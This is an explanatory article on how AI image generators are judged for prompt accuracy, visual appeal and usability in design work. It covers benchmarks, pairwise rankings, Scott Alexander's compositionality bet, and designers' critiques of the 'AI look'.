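# Can AI image generators produce graphics that designers would use?

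## Whether a generated picture is correct, attractive or usable

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is an AI model that makes a picture from a written instruction, called a prompt. The prompt can run from three words to several paragraphs, and within seconds the model can produce a photograph-like scene, a drawing, or a whole poster with its headline in place. Most current generators can also edit an existing picture. They are widely used. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported more than 3 billion images a week in September, and its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported 4 billion a week in November.

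Older generators such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which start from random visual noise and remove it in many small steps until a picture emerges that fits the text. Several newer ones work more like chatbots, which write by predicting one fragment of text after another. According to Max Woolf, cited in Willison (2026), OpenAI's gpt-image-1 and Google's first Nano Banana generate a sequence of small units and then decode it into an image. Nano Banana uses 1,290 units per picture.

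Lettering was for years the quickest way to spot a generated graphic. It has improved over the same period. In December 2025 Willison judged the latest OpenAI and Google models usable for graphics with a lot of text, although the infographic he had just made still had garbled words along the bottom. But in June 2026 Nano Banana 2 Lite, then Google's cheapest image model, misspelled "Forest Festival" two different ways in one picture.

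Research on generated design appears a few months after the products are released. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a November benchmark that compares generated designs with award-winning ones, tested several generators, including four of the best known. OpenAI makes two of these, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, which it recommends for precise editing, and GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, its faster everyday model. The others are Google's Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 5.0 Pro from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In late September, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks generators by public vote, put the two OpenAI models in the top two places, Nano Banana Pro eleventh and Seedream 5.0 Pro fifteenth.

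All three companies have since released newer models. Google released Nano Banana 2.1 on 6 October (Schwartz, *Nano Banana 2.1 Now In Google AI Mode In Search*, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-Image-2.6, in the same two versions, on 4 November. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered the ranking on Arena, another public voting site, in the last week of November. It ranked eleventh, the highest of any Chinese model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The newest model is Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3.1 Image, dated 3 December. According to the company's *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), it places above Nano Banana 2.1 in outside rankings.

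### One poster, three questions

Suppose a town library wants a poster telling residents that it will stay open until 10 p.m. every Thursday, starting on 14 January. It particularly wants to reach people who work or study during the day. A staff member gives this brief to an image generator and keeps three of the results.

One poster is close to perfect on prompt adherence, meaning how faithfully a picture shows what the prompt asked for, but it is too cluttered for any designer to print. It shows the library, a clock at ten, a row of books and some cheerful readers, and the day, date and hour are all spelled correctly. However, the headline, clock and readers are all about the same size, so viewers can't tell where to look first, and the type sits on top of a busy bookshelf.

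Another poster shows a dark street with a single lit window at the end, the library's reading room. People stop to look at it. The date underneath is 41 January. The poster does very well on visual appeal, which is how attractive, coherent and polished a picture looks to the person judging it, but the library would get calls asking for the correct date.

The last one has the facts right and looks good, but it isn't usable. A picture is usable if somebody could use it for its purpose in professional work, as it is or after small changes. Here the typeface is similar to the library's but not the same, and the green is slightly different from the library's. The file is one flat image, so a designer can't simply retype the headline when the hours change in summer. The staff also can't make a matching bookmark and web banner from it without starting again.

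This boundary is moving because generators have become better at small changes. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that Google's image app had become less likely to make edits the user hadn't requested. Black Forest Labs promises studios that they can revise a detail without changing the rest of an approved image. If those claims hold up in daily use, the library could change the closing hour by typing a sentence, but it still wouldn't have a layered file or its own typeface.

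In February 2026, Willison gave Nano Banana Pro the code changes behind a new feature in one of his programs and asked for a webcomic explaining the feature. The comic explained it correctly, step by step, in six legible panels, but he decided it was not good enough to publish with the release notes. He did think the method was worth exploring as a private aid to thinking.

A test that looks only for the requested items will miss faults in what the generator adds. Willison describes a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. Without being asked, the generator added a road sign that read "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". The sign suits a joke, but an invented slogan or telephone number on the library's poster would be a serious fault.

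### What a brief leaves open

The library's request is a brief, which is a client's statement of what a design is for and what it must contain. A prompt is whatever text the generator receives. Sometimes the prompt is just the brief, but often it goes further and describes the picture itself, such as a deep blue street at night with one yellow window at the lower right and a white headline across the top.

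A detailed prompt of that kind is fairly easy to mark, because anyone can see whether the street is blue and the window is at the lower right. It suits checklist tests, the benchmarks that check requested objects, colours, counts, positions and words one at a time. The library's brief gives such a test hardly anything to check beyond the day, the date, the hour and the fact that this is a library. The cluttered poster gets full marks, as would a sheet of plain black type or the best poster of the year.

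Chen and colleagues build their benchmark around this difficulty. They give the example of a music festival poster, which could use photography, abstract graphics or lettering alone and still meet the same brief. Checking that the requested content is present cannot show which design works better. One brief in the benchmark is for a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal. The poster must present the event as a collective swim, encourage people to join, and make clear that swimmers need a ticket. The brief does not specify a colour, a layout or an image.

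Chen and colleagues based their design briefs on works that had won prizes in two design competitions. Describing a winning poster would have turned its designer's choices into requirements, so they had an AI model write each brief from the work and its published background, generally leaving composition, colour, typography and visual metaphor open. An automatic review then rejected any brief that allowed only one kind of solution. The final set has 403 design tasks. The briefs are reconstructions, and the original clients may have asked for something quite different. The generators also received only text and returned one still image, so the tasks test ideas and looks much more than whether a library could match the image to its bookmarks.

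A checklist can also wrongly penalise what a designer did on purpose. Some posters obscure their lettering or look half-finished because that suits the subject. Under the scoring instructions in *DesignTaste*, a design therefore gets no credit merely for including or omitting text, and the judge must separate deliberate roughness from accidental error. A list of required items can't make that distinction, because doing so requires a judgement about what the design is meant to achieve. A checklist is still the right way to catch wrong dates, which make a poster useless however good the idea.

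### Scores out of ten

Since a checklist is not enough, somebody has to judge the picture. One way is to use a rating scale, on which the judge gives a single picture one score or separate scores for several qualities. *DesignTaste* uses whole numbers from 0 to 10 and combines them into a weighted mark out of 100. It scores five qualities: how original the idea is (30 per cent), how well the design conveys its theme (20), how well the colour and style work (20), how well the layout guides the eye (15) and how well the details hold together (15).

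The choice of weights can change which design wins. In an invented example, a safe poster for the library scores 6 for originality and 8 for each of the other four qualities, while a bold one scores 9 for originality and 7 for each of the others. With the weights in *DesignTaste*, the bold poster wins by 76 to 74. If all five qualities count equally, the same marks make the safe poster win by 76 to 74.

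Ratings can show that a picture is poor in absolute terms and where it fails. But judges use the scale differently. One designer may give a 7 to a picture that another gives a 5, and many people avoid both ends of the scale, so averages bunch together. On the poster briefs in *DesignTaste*, the six generators and the prize-winning human designers all have means between 72 and 80.

### Choosing between two

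In a pairwise comparison, the judge instead sees two pictures made for the same prompt and picks the better one, which most people find easier than scoring each one. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes a public test of this kind by Artificial Analysis. The company chose two generators at random, gave both the same prompt, and showed visitors the prompt with the two pictures. The visitors chose the picture that better reflected the prompt.

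A pile of such choices is not yet a ranking, since each generator has met different opponents. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every generator a single number for its strength. If generator A has strength a and generator B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where e is the constant 2.718. Equal strengths give 1/(1 + 1), an even chance. Suppose A's strength is 1.20 and B's is 0.75, a gap of 0.45. Then e^(−0.45) is about 0.64, and 1/1.64 comes to 0.61, so A should win about 61 per cent of the time. A gap of 0.9 gives 71 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88.

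In practice, a program starts from the recorded choices and searches for the strengths that make them most probable. With only two generators, the gap in strength can be calculated directly. If A won 61 of 100 comparisons, the gap is the natural logarithm of 61/39, or about 0.45. With many generators, the program can estimate the gap between A and C well even if they were never compared with each other, provided that both were compared with B often enough.

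Only the gaps between strengths matter in the formula, so one score has to be fixed as a starting point. Artificial Analysis appears to do this by holding FLUX.2 [dev] at exactly 1,000. Its scores, like Arena's, use the Elo scale from chess, which is the same formula with the strengths multiplied by a constant. On the usual version of that scale, a gap of 0.45 becomes about 78 points. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over the previous model, which means that people shown one picture from each would prefer the new model's only about 61 times in 100.

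In late September, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst scored 1,195 on the Artificial Analysis list and Nano Banana Pro, in eleventh place, scored 1,100. By the same conversion, voters would prefer Sunburst's picture only about 63 per cent of the time. Flare's score of 1,189 is too close to Sunburst's to separate the two, because both scores have a margin of 9 points either way. Sunburst would win almost every time against Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model at the bottom of the list. Newer models do not always score higher. In the art category on Arena (2026), at the end of November, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst had 1,422 points and its successor, at a medium quality setting, had 1,418.

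No such ranking can show whether a picture is good enough to use, because one of two unprintable posters still has to win. Midjourney v6 led the Artificial Analysis test in its early days, but by September 2026 it ranked 115th of 165 because the competition had improved. A vote also combines the three questions about the library's poster into one. A visitor glancing at two pictures may well choose the one with the lit window over the cluttered one without reading as far as the date.

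### Who is looking

A designer judging the library's poster will probably look first at the layout and type. The head librarian, who is the client, wants the hours to be right and the poster to be recognisably the library's. A passer-by either notices it or walks on. Software can now judge too. Preference models are trained on human choices between pictures, and model judges are general AI models instructed to mark pictures. These human and software judges may disagree, and a result from one does not automatically hold for the others.

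Artificial Analysis and the poster briefs in *DesignTaste* rank Flare and Nano Banana Pro in opposite orders. Public voters on Artificial Analysis put Flare 89 points ahead, enough to win about five comparisons in eight. On the *DesignTaste* posters, which a model judged, Nano Banana Pro led by 75.2 to 74.7. Half a point is very little with one picture per brief, and the two tests used different prompts as well as different judges. Flare scored higher on the benchmark's other 303 tasks. The reversal alone therefore doesn't show that model judges and people prefer different pictures, but it is a good reason to check who judged and what they compared when a headline calls one generator "better".

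Chen and colleagues chose software over designers' judgment, which they considered professional but "subjective and costly". There is some evidence that it is subjective. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026), written for Everypixel, a company with its own image-making service, reports a test in which thirteen production professionals compared the leading generators. Weak models were easy to rank because they produced broken anatomy and nonsense lettering, but the judges no longer agreed on which picture was better when they compared the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs in the overall comparison, but showed no statistically clear advantage when compared with them directly.

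## Four views of how far image generators have come

Almost no one who has followed image generators since 2022 disputes that they have improved. People disagree about what is still missing and who can judge that. Some think the hard part was drawing the right things in the right places, and that quality is now improving too. Critics reply that a picture can look finished and still be poor design. Others doubt that there is a single standard of quality, because good designers want different things. A fourth group would let the audience judge, whatever designers think. These views overlap, and the same person can hold two of them.

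### Drawing the right things was the hard part

The best-known argument for this view began in May 2022, when the blogger Scott Alexander wanted twelve stained-glass scenes on the virtues of rational thought to print on film and stick to a window. The artists he asked balked, so he borrowed a friend's access to DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's newest generator. He described the results in *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The pictures of Charles Darwin studying finches mostly came out well. He also asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. None of those pictures had the key, and DALL-E 2 put a stained-glass window in the library instead of drawing the whole scene as stained glass.

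Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of this, perhaps within months. A commenter, Vitor, thought that naive, because a generator would need something like an internal model of the world to keep track of who was holding what. They were arguing about compositionality, the ability to combine parts correctly, so that the fox wears the lipstick and not the astronaut. They bet $100 on it. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best generator available, which Alexander could choose, five prompts:

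- in stained glass, the woman in the library with the raven and the key
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

The generator would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three of the five prompts produced at least one picture that was correct in every detail. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle disputes.

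These terms set a strict standard for each picture but required little reliability. If a generator gets a scene right with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − (1 − p)^10. For p = 0.07, this is about 0.52. A generator that drew each scene correctly in only 7% of tries would have won the bet slightly more often than not.

Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, saying Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Imagen did not draw people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI employs people to grade AI output, had his graders judge the pictures. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the ball was more orange than red. The graders accepted only the cat, and Alexander agreed to wait.

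The community forecast in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance at 90 per cent, but no model won the bet that year. When Edwin Chen tested again in January 2024, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 got two prompts right. His report, *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024), opens with a picture that he called beautiful but that did not match his prompt.

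By December 2024, a later Google generator, Imagen 3, appeared to have done enough to win. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, judged four of its five scenes correct, all but the stained glass. Alexander later counted three, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm it and let the bet continue. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model produced all five scenes correctly at the first attempt, meeting a far stricter standard than the bet required. Alexander announced the result that July in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* on Astral Codex Ten, and Gwern agreed that he had won. Alexander also conceded that the graders had been right to reject the earlier models, which had sometimes been correct by coincidence.

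The bet covered what each scene contained and the medium it imitated, but not whether the five pictures were well composed or looked like a set. Matching had been half of Alexander's original problem. He complained in 2022 that he could never count on getting two scenes in the same style, which ended his plan for twelve windows. The winning pictures also had an overall yellow tint, which Gwern allowed for when he accepted the basketball as red. The bet had no way to count the tint as a fault, though a designer would have had to remove it.

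Alexander remarked that DALL-E 3's pictures had higher artistic quality than the earlier ones and that the 2025 set was much better at matching the requested styles, but he made no claim about taste. His main argument was about understanding. He argued that critics keep naming things they say pattern-matching can never do, and that better pattern-matching later does them.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such claims, accepted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won the specific bet, but not that this showed the general problem was solved. In the replies on Astral Codex Ten, he objected that developers can train on published examples. Alexander had himself reported a failure, in which he asked 4o for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specified headline, and the raven with its key. The raven ended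 up on a shoulder that was not properly attached to the fox. One reader thought the image was still closer to the request than most artists' first draft for a client, and fixed the shoulder in two steps with Google's Gemini. Generators have since improved, and in April 2026 ChatGPT Images 2.0 drew the stack of horse, astronaut, pelican and bicycle that Willison described.

Extending this view to design assumes that layout and style will improve with the same progress that fixed the llama's tail. The best precedent is lettering, which depends on both accuracy and craft and went from gibberish to whole legible comics in four years. People who make this assumption should expect quality ratings to rise with prompt adherence from one release to the next, and today's complaints about looks to seem dated within a few years.

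### A picture can look finished and still be poor design

Raymond Arnold has an art background and helped develop LessWrong's watercolour look. In *Please stop using mediocre AI art in your posts*, Arnold (2024) asked fellow writers to stop opening their essays with DALL-E 3 pictures that made the web feel "tacky". He wanted wide pictures instead of the default square, more attempts, and some thought about mood as well as subject. None of his advice was about missing objects. Even an illustration for a Facebook event usually took him at least 5 rounds in Midjourney, with four options in each, and often 20 rounds, or 80 pictures. Work he cared about could take hundreds of rounds and then some retouching in Photoshop.

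One reader replied that progress had made things worse, because DALL-E 3's style was far inferior to that of the unnamed model it replaced in Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. DALL-E 3 did make fewer visual errors and follow complex prompts much better. Arnold ran one prompt, about liability rules for AI, through several versions of Midjourney and liked version 3 for being good but still a bit strange, while someone else preferred version 4. These opinions come from a few people, who were judging a small number of pictures from models that are now old.

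Another commenter suggested an explanation, which researchers call mode collapse. A generator can produce many different pictures for any prompt. Developers often finish its training by showing people pairs of pictures and making the kind they prefer more likely. If raters tend to choose bright, obvious pictures over risky ones, the generator gradually stops producing the risky ones.

In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, Gwern, who judged Alexander's bet, has a stricter test for whether a picture is worth including. Gwern argues that if a prompt could replace its picture with no loss, the picture gave the reader no information. By that standard, a library poster with a clock, some books and some smiling readers adds nothing to the brief.

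He puts rough numbers on this, in bits. A choice between two equally likely options is worth 1 bit, a choice among four is worth 2, and a choice among N is worth log₂ N. He estimates that most blog illustrations are the first result of a prompt of one to three words, and that such a prompt adds fewer than 10 bits. For his own site's error page he made a picture of a staring eye in a jar, which stands for an artificial mind that will eventually escape. His contributions to it came to about 65 bits:

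| What Gwern contributed | Bits, at most |
|---|---|
| More than 9,000 earlier ratings that tuned Midjourney to his taste | 13 |
| A style reference, chosen from perhaps 1,000 | 9 |
| A prompt of about 40 characters, at half a bit each | 20 |
| Choosing the best of four pictures, 5 to 10 times | 20 |
| Erasing and regenerating about a ninth of the picture | 2 |
| Choosing between two ways of enlarging it | 1 |

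The top row is doubtful because the logarithm measures only one choice among 9,000 options, and 9,000 separate ratings could carry far more information. The count also measures what the maker put in, which viewers may not recover. Gwern admits that few readers will catch his allusions, though he thinks they can sense that the allusions are there.

His estimate that 6 times the information took him perhaps 100 times the effort is more useful here. He spent part of that effort rejecting mangled pictures, which a better generator would spare him. But he expects even a flawless generator to fall several bits short of what a particular page needs, because it lacks information about what the author is trying to say. Newer generators have narrowed this gap since he wrote, because they can work from background material, as Nano Banana Pro did for Willison's webcomic.

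The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar argument about art in general, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. He said that art comes from making many choices, and that a hundred-word prompt contains about a hundred of them, so the program has to make the rest.

Krea, a company that makes AI tools for creative work, gave the most technical version of the critics' view. In July 2025 it released FLUX.1 Krea, a generator it had built with Black Forest Labs, and an essay, *Open Weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, that tried to explain the "AI look". *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (Breunig, 2025) describes this look as shiny, bright pictures with waxy skin and too much background blur. In passages Breunig quotes, Krea argues that developers competed on whether a model could put a horse on an astronaut or fill a wine glass to the brim, and that newer models lost the messy, varied look of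 earlier generators' pictures as a result.

Krea also blamed the software that picks training pictures. Developers commonly use LAION Aesthetics to find attractive ones, but Krea found that it strongly favours women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. A generator trained on the pictures it selects picks up the same biases. Many such scoring programs also shrink each picture to 224 pixels on a side, according to a summary of Krea's essay in LoraAI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*. Shrinking a picture to that size removes most skin texture and small type.

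Breunig compared the new model, FLUX.1 Krea, with OpenAI's generator by giving both a chatbot's detailed descriptions of three photographs. He had started with vague prompts, but these mostly showed what each model assumed about the subject, while detailed prompts held the content steady so that only the style varied. He found OpenAI's picture of a cat on a cabinet "unquestionably more correct" but much preferred Krea's. OpenAI's version of his portrait was shiny and blurred, while Krea's had no trace of the AI look. He was the only judge and used only three pictures, but in the cat example he clearly ranked the same two images in opposite orders for accuracy and appeal.

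If these critics are right, scores for prompt adherence can keep rising without changing designers' opinions, and unedited first attempts will still be recognisable as AI images. But Krea's own result is evidence against the more pessimistic versions of this view. If a company can remove much of the AI look by choosing its training data more carefully, then the look comes from decisions that developers can change.

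### There is no single quality to fall short of

Krea also concluded that collecting opinions from as many people as possible helps with lettering, anatomy and prompt adherence, because these have right answers. It thinks that pooling tastes does harm, because taste has no right answer. Its example is one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawing. A model could learn to please either of them, but merging their preferences produces something that neither much wants.

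For example, suppose the first user gives the photograph 9 out of 10, the drawing 2, and a blend of the two styles 6. The second user gives the drawing 9, the photograph 2 and the blend 6. The photograph and the drawing both average 5.5, and the blend averages 6. A generator that learns to maximise the average will therefore make the blend for everyone, although each user could have had an image they rated 9.

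On this view the remedy is a generator that people can steer. Krea released its next model, Krea 2, in 2026. *Introducing Krea 2* (Krea, 2026) separates what a picture should contain from how it should look, and says that most generators handle content well but produce a polished, safe style. Users of Krea 2 can supply pictures as style references, set how strongly each one counts, and mix several. They can also choose whether a batch should be uniform or varied. Alexander had no such controls for his twelve windows, although he predicted in 2022 that showing a generator another picture would help.

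*Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the engineers tried to keep variety in the model from the start. They used quality scores only to discard extremely poor pictures, since a scoring program may mark down blur that a photographer intended. They saw a house style form in a separate program that expands short prompts into detailed ones. Because this program was trained mainly on how good the resulting pictures looked, it could settle on one safe style that scored well. The engineers countered this with a reward for variety among the pictures from one prompt, and variety collapsed again whenever that reward was too small. They give no figures for this, but their account is the closest thing to a direct observation of the process that Arnold's commenter had described.

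Even so, Krea still relied on averaged preferences. The final training stage depends mainly on a single program that gives each picture one score for attractiveness. The engineers fitted it to choices between pairs of pictures, using the Bradley–Terry formula that public rankings also use. A model still needs a default look for users who don't specify a style, and that look has to come from somebody's taste. Lee and colleagues report that Krea 2 reached the top ten on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, so trying to preserve variety did not ruin its standing with voters.

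Gwern's arithmetic also offers some support. By his estimate, the ratings that taught Midjourney his taste contributed about two thirds as much to a picture as his prompt did, and once he had made them, they took no further effort on later pictures.

People who hold this view expect designers to split when they compare strong generators, as the production professionals in Rebules's test did, and they expect the split to follow differences in taste that stay the same from test to test. They also expect better controls to help designers more than a better default would. Their hardest problem is deciding which disagreements count as taste. The date 41 January is clearly an error and preferring blue to green is a matter of taste, but the cluttered library poster is harder to classify. Arnold would probably call the clutter a plain fault, but some posters are hard to read on purpose.

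### The audience decides

A poster advertising longer library hours is meant to bring people in on Thursday evenings. A designer who calls it weak is partly predicting that it won't, and may be wrong. On this view, if residents read the poster and come, it was good enough, and any remaining objections matter mainly to other designers. Advertising experiments, which show pictures to the public and measure the response, rest on the same assumption.

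Alexander presented some of his stained glass Darwin pictures as failures, describing them as "disastrous". Soon afterwards, Boing Boing's *DALL-E is very good at designing stained glass windows* (2022) reproduced three of these and praised them as complete works, in which even the mistakes seemed to have a hidden purpose. Neither writer was judging as a designer, so the episode shows only that a viewer can enjoy pictures that disappointed their maker.

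Some of the critics partly concede the point. Arnold wrote that his training had probably left him with "snooty connoisseurship syndrome", and that nobody had voted for the watercolour style he was defending. Gwern changed the colours of an illustration after readers complained that it was too red. He also proposed showing readers an article with pictures from different stages of his process, from the first rough sample to the final choice, to test whether their satisfaction rises with the effort. He predicted that it would rise a lot. If readers were equally happy with the first sample, most of his work would have been for his own benefit.

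Ordinary people's preferences give only modest support to critics of the AI look. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that the model, which was designed to avoid that look, beat earlier open models in human preference tests but only matched the company's closed model, FLUX1.1 [pro]. Someone who sides with the audience can conclude that the look bothers enthusiasts more than it bothers everyone else.

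People who hold this view should expect generated pictures to do well with the public even when designers mark them down. But Arnold was complaining about what happens to a whole website, or the whole web, when thousands of people use the same sort of picture. A test of a single post might show that its illustration attracted readers and still miss this harm.

### Five questions on which the views part

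People who think depiction was the hard part expect accuracy and quality to improve together, but under Krea's account, one can rise while the other stalls or falls. To find out which view is right, people would have to rate the same pictures for both, over several generations of models. Alexander's five prompts can't test this, because his graders marked only accuracy.

Public votes mostly compare image generators with each other, so they are little help in judging whether generated pictures match professional ones. A fair test compares a generated picture with human work for the same brief, preferably without telling the judges which is which.

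If designers agree on what good design is, it makes sense to measure how far image generators are from it. If they disagree, the right response depends on what they disagree about. A disagreement about whether a headline is legible is worth resolving, but one about photography and drawing may be a reason to give users better controls.

Paid work also has requirements that a single picture can't meet. Alexander needed twelve windows in one style, and Arnold finished his best pictures in Photoshop. People who think quality is improving as accuracy did have to show that the improvement extends to sets of matching pictures and to files that somebody can revise.

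The last question is whose response counts, which measurement can only partly answer. Tests can show whether designers and audiences prefer the same pictures, and if they do, it hardly matters which group is tested. If they differ, the client still has to decide whether a graphic should attract attention this week or keep an organisation recognisable for years, and designers and passers-by are not equally good judges of those two things.

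## Whether more accurate pictures are also judged better

Testing whether accuracy and quality improve together requires a score for each. Human judges, or software that imitates them, score quality. Software does most of the accuracy scoring, and it makes mistakes even on questions with a definite answer, such as whether a picture contains three apples.

### How software scores accuracy

GenEval, which Dhruba Ghosh, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Ludwig Schmidt published in 2023, tests image generators with plain prompts such as "a photo of three apples". An object detector outlines the objects in each picture, and its output shows which objects are there, how many there are and where they are. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, helps check the colours.

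GenEval's detector has stayed the same while the pictures have changed. Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, asked GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 of their own pictures that GenEval had failed. It judged 190 correct, including one of a backpack in which the detector had found no backpack. One AI model checking another isn't conclusive, but a test that wrongly fails so many pictures is a poor guide to which generator is better. GenEval scores are also close to the maximum. FLUX.2-Klein-9B, a small open model from Black Forest Labs, scores 85 per cent, and picking the best of 32 attempts raises that to 96.

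TIFA, also from 2023, uses questions instead. A language model writes questions based on the prompt, and a model that can interpret pictures answers them. For the library poster, the questions might be whether there is a clock, whether it shows ten and whether the headline says Thursday. The score is the share of answers that match the prompt. In *VisualPrompter*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a later variant that links the questions, so that if the clock is missing, the question about its time fails automatically.

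VQAScore is the probability that a model answers yes to a single question, whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. A picture can therefore get 0.86 instead of a plain pass or fail, but you can't tell from that number whether the clock or the date was wrong.

GenEval 2, which Amita Kamath and colleagues released in December 2025 to correct the drift in the original, goes back to separate requirements. It has 800 prompts with three to ten requirements each, and one of the hardest asks for "two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits behind a black violin". For each requirement, the test records the probability that a model looking at the picture gives the right answer. It then combines these probabilities in two ways. The arithmetic mean estimates what share of the individual requirements a generator meets. The geometric mean estimates how well it meets all of them together:

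GM = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a picture has a 0.99 probability of meeting each of nine requirements and a 0.001 probability of meeting a tenth. The arithmetic mean of the ten probabilities is 0.89, but the geometric mean is 0.50.

Mun and colleagues report that FLUX.2-Klein-9B scores 79 per cent on the arithmetic measure and 34 per cent on the geometric one. Its geometric score falls from 63 on prompts with three requirements to 17 on prompts with ten. Qwen-Image-2512, an open model from Alibaba, scores 31 on a sample of 240 prompts. The highest geometric score they report is 71, reached by having the FLUX model check and correct its own pictures. The leading commercial generators may do better than these open ones, but the reported scores leave clear room for improvement.

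### Rankings of whole models

The best evidence that accuracy and quality rise together comes from Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Bench*. The team, from Alibaba, gave 18 generators the same 1,000 prompts and had professional reviewers mark the pictures from 1 to 10 on five qualities. One is alignment, which is their word for prompt adherence, and another is aesthetics. Three of the companies had several releases in the test:

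| Generator | Alignment | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 5.48 | 5.32 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 7.64 | 7.46 |
| GPT Image 2 | 8.96 | 9.19 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 4.98 | 4.88 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 5.65 | 5.52 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 6.59 | 6.39 |
| Qwen Image | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Qwen Image 2512 | 5.62 | 5.51 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | 7.21 | 6.84 |

This is what Alexander's side would predict, since every new release gained on both scales. Across all 18 generators, the correlation between the two columns is 0.998, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 a perfect one. The generators rank in exactly the same order on both scales.

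The reviewers' rankings for aesthetics and alignment match suspiciously closely. Eight of the generators have aesthetics marks between 4.4 and 5.6, so close together that a few should change places if the two qualities were separate. The rankings for the other three qualities, including creativity, each differ from the alignment ranking by a single swap of neighbours. Reviewers may have formed one general impression of a picture and let it influence all five marks, which psychologists call the halo effect. Li and colleagues also trained a program to mark 56 narrower points one at a time, and its rankings for aesthetics and alignment matched less closely. It placed Seedream 4.0 fifth for aesthetics and tenth for alignment, while the human reviewers placed it tenth for both.

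The meaning of the marks also depends on the reviewers, whom Li and colleagues call senior experts. The 80 annotators who marked pictures to train the program all had art-academy degrees, with backgrounds in photography, directing or fine arts, so graphic designers may have had little influence. GPT Image 2's 9.19 puts it well ahead of the other generators. But unlike *DesignTaste*, the benchmark with the award-winning posters, this one included no human-made work, so the score doesn't show how close GPT Image 2 is to a professional standard.

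*DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve open models and got a very different result. FLUX.2-Klein-9B ranked first for accuracy and ninth for aesthetics. FLUX.1 Krea, which was built to avoid the AI look, ranked fourth for accuracy and first for aesthetics. SDXL, released in 2023, ranked last for accuracy and second for aesthetics. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the two sets of ranks is about −0.1, so a model's accuracy rank is almost no help in predicting its aesthetics rank.

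In this study, however, software did all the judging, with a separate program and separate prompts for each quality. Only one program scored aesthetics, and biases like those Krea found in LAION Aesthetics could produce such an order by themselves. So the people in the Alibaba study may not have fully distinguished the two qualities, while the programs in this one may have separated them more than people would.

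### Designers' scores for ads and brand images

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) had 28 working professionals from 13 countries judge AI output in the kind of work they do. The study comes from Contra, a network of freelance creatives. Its 93 prompts covered five fields, two of which, ad images and brand images, concern still pictures. The prompts were based on professionals' own prompts and work samples, and they followed a job through three stages: ideation, when the designer is looking for a direction; mockup, when the chosen direction takes shape; and refinement, when only specific corrections remain.

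For each prompt, the professionals saw work from four models without knowing which was which. They first chose between every possible pair. Then they scored each picture from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence, for usability in the campaign, and for visual appeal. At the refinement stage of the ad images, the average scores were:

| Generator | Adherence | Usability | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 4.13 | 3.73 | 3.23 |
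| Nano Banana Pro | 4.03 | 3.53 | 2.97 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 4.00 | 4.23 | 3.90 |
| FLUX.2 Pro | 3.63 | 3.67 | 3.00 |

Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5 followed the instructions equally well, so an accuracy score would not have separated them, but designers rated Seedream almost a full point higher for appeal and 0.7 higher for usability. In written comments, they complained about Nano Banana Pro's typography and its treatment of the product. Typography came up in 3 per cent of comments on ad images at the ideation stage and in about 34 per cent by refinement.

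This is the most dramatic case in the image results, and the rest are mixed. At the ideation stage for ad images, GPT Image 1.5 ranked first for adherence and last for appeal, while Seedream 4.5 ranked last for adherence and first for appeal, although the gaps were small. At the mockup stage, the models ranked in the same order on both measures. For brand images, the two rankings also matched at ideation and refinement. At mockup, only the bottom two models swapped places, and their appeal scores differed by 0.04 points.

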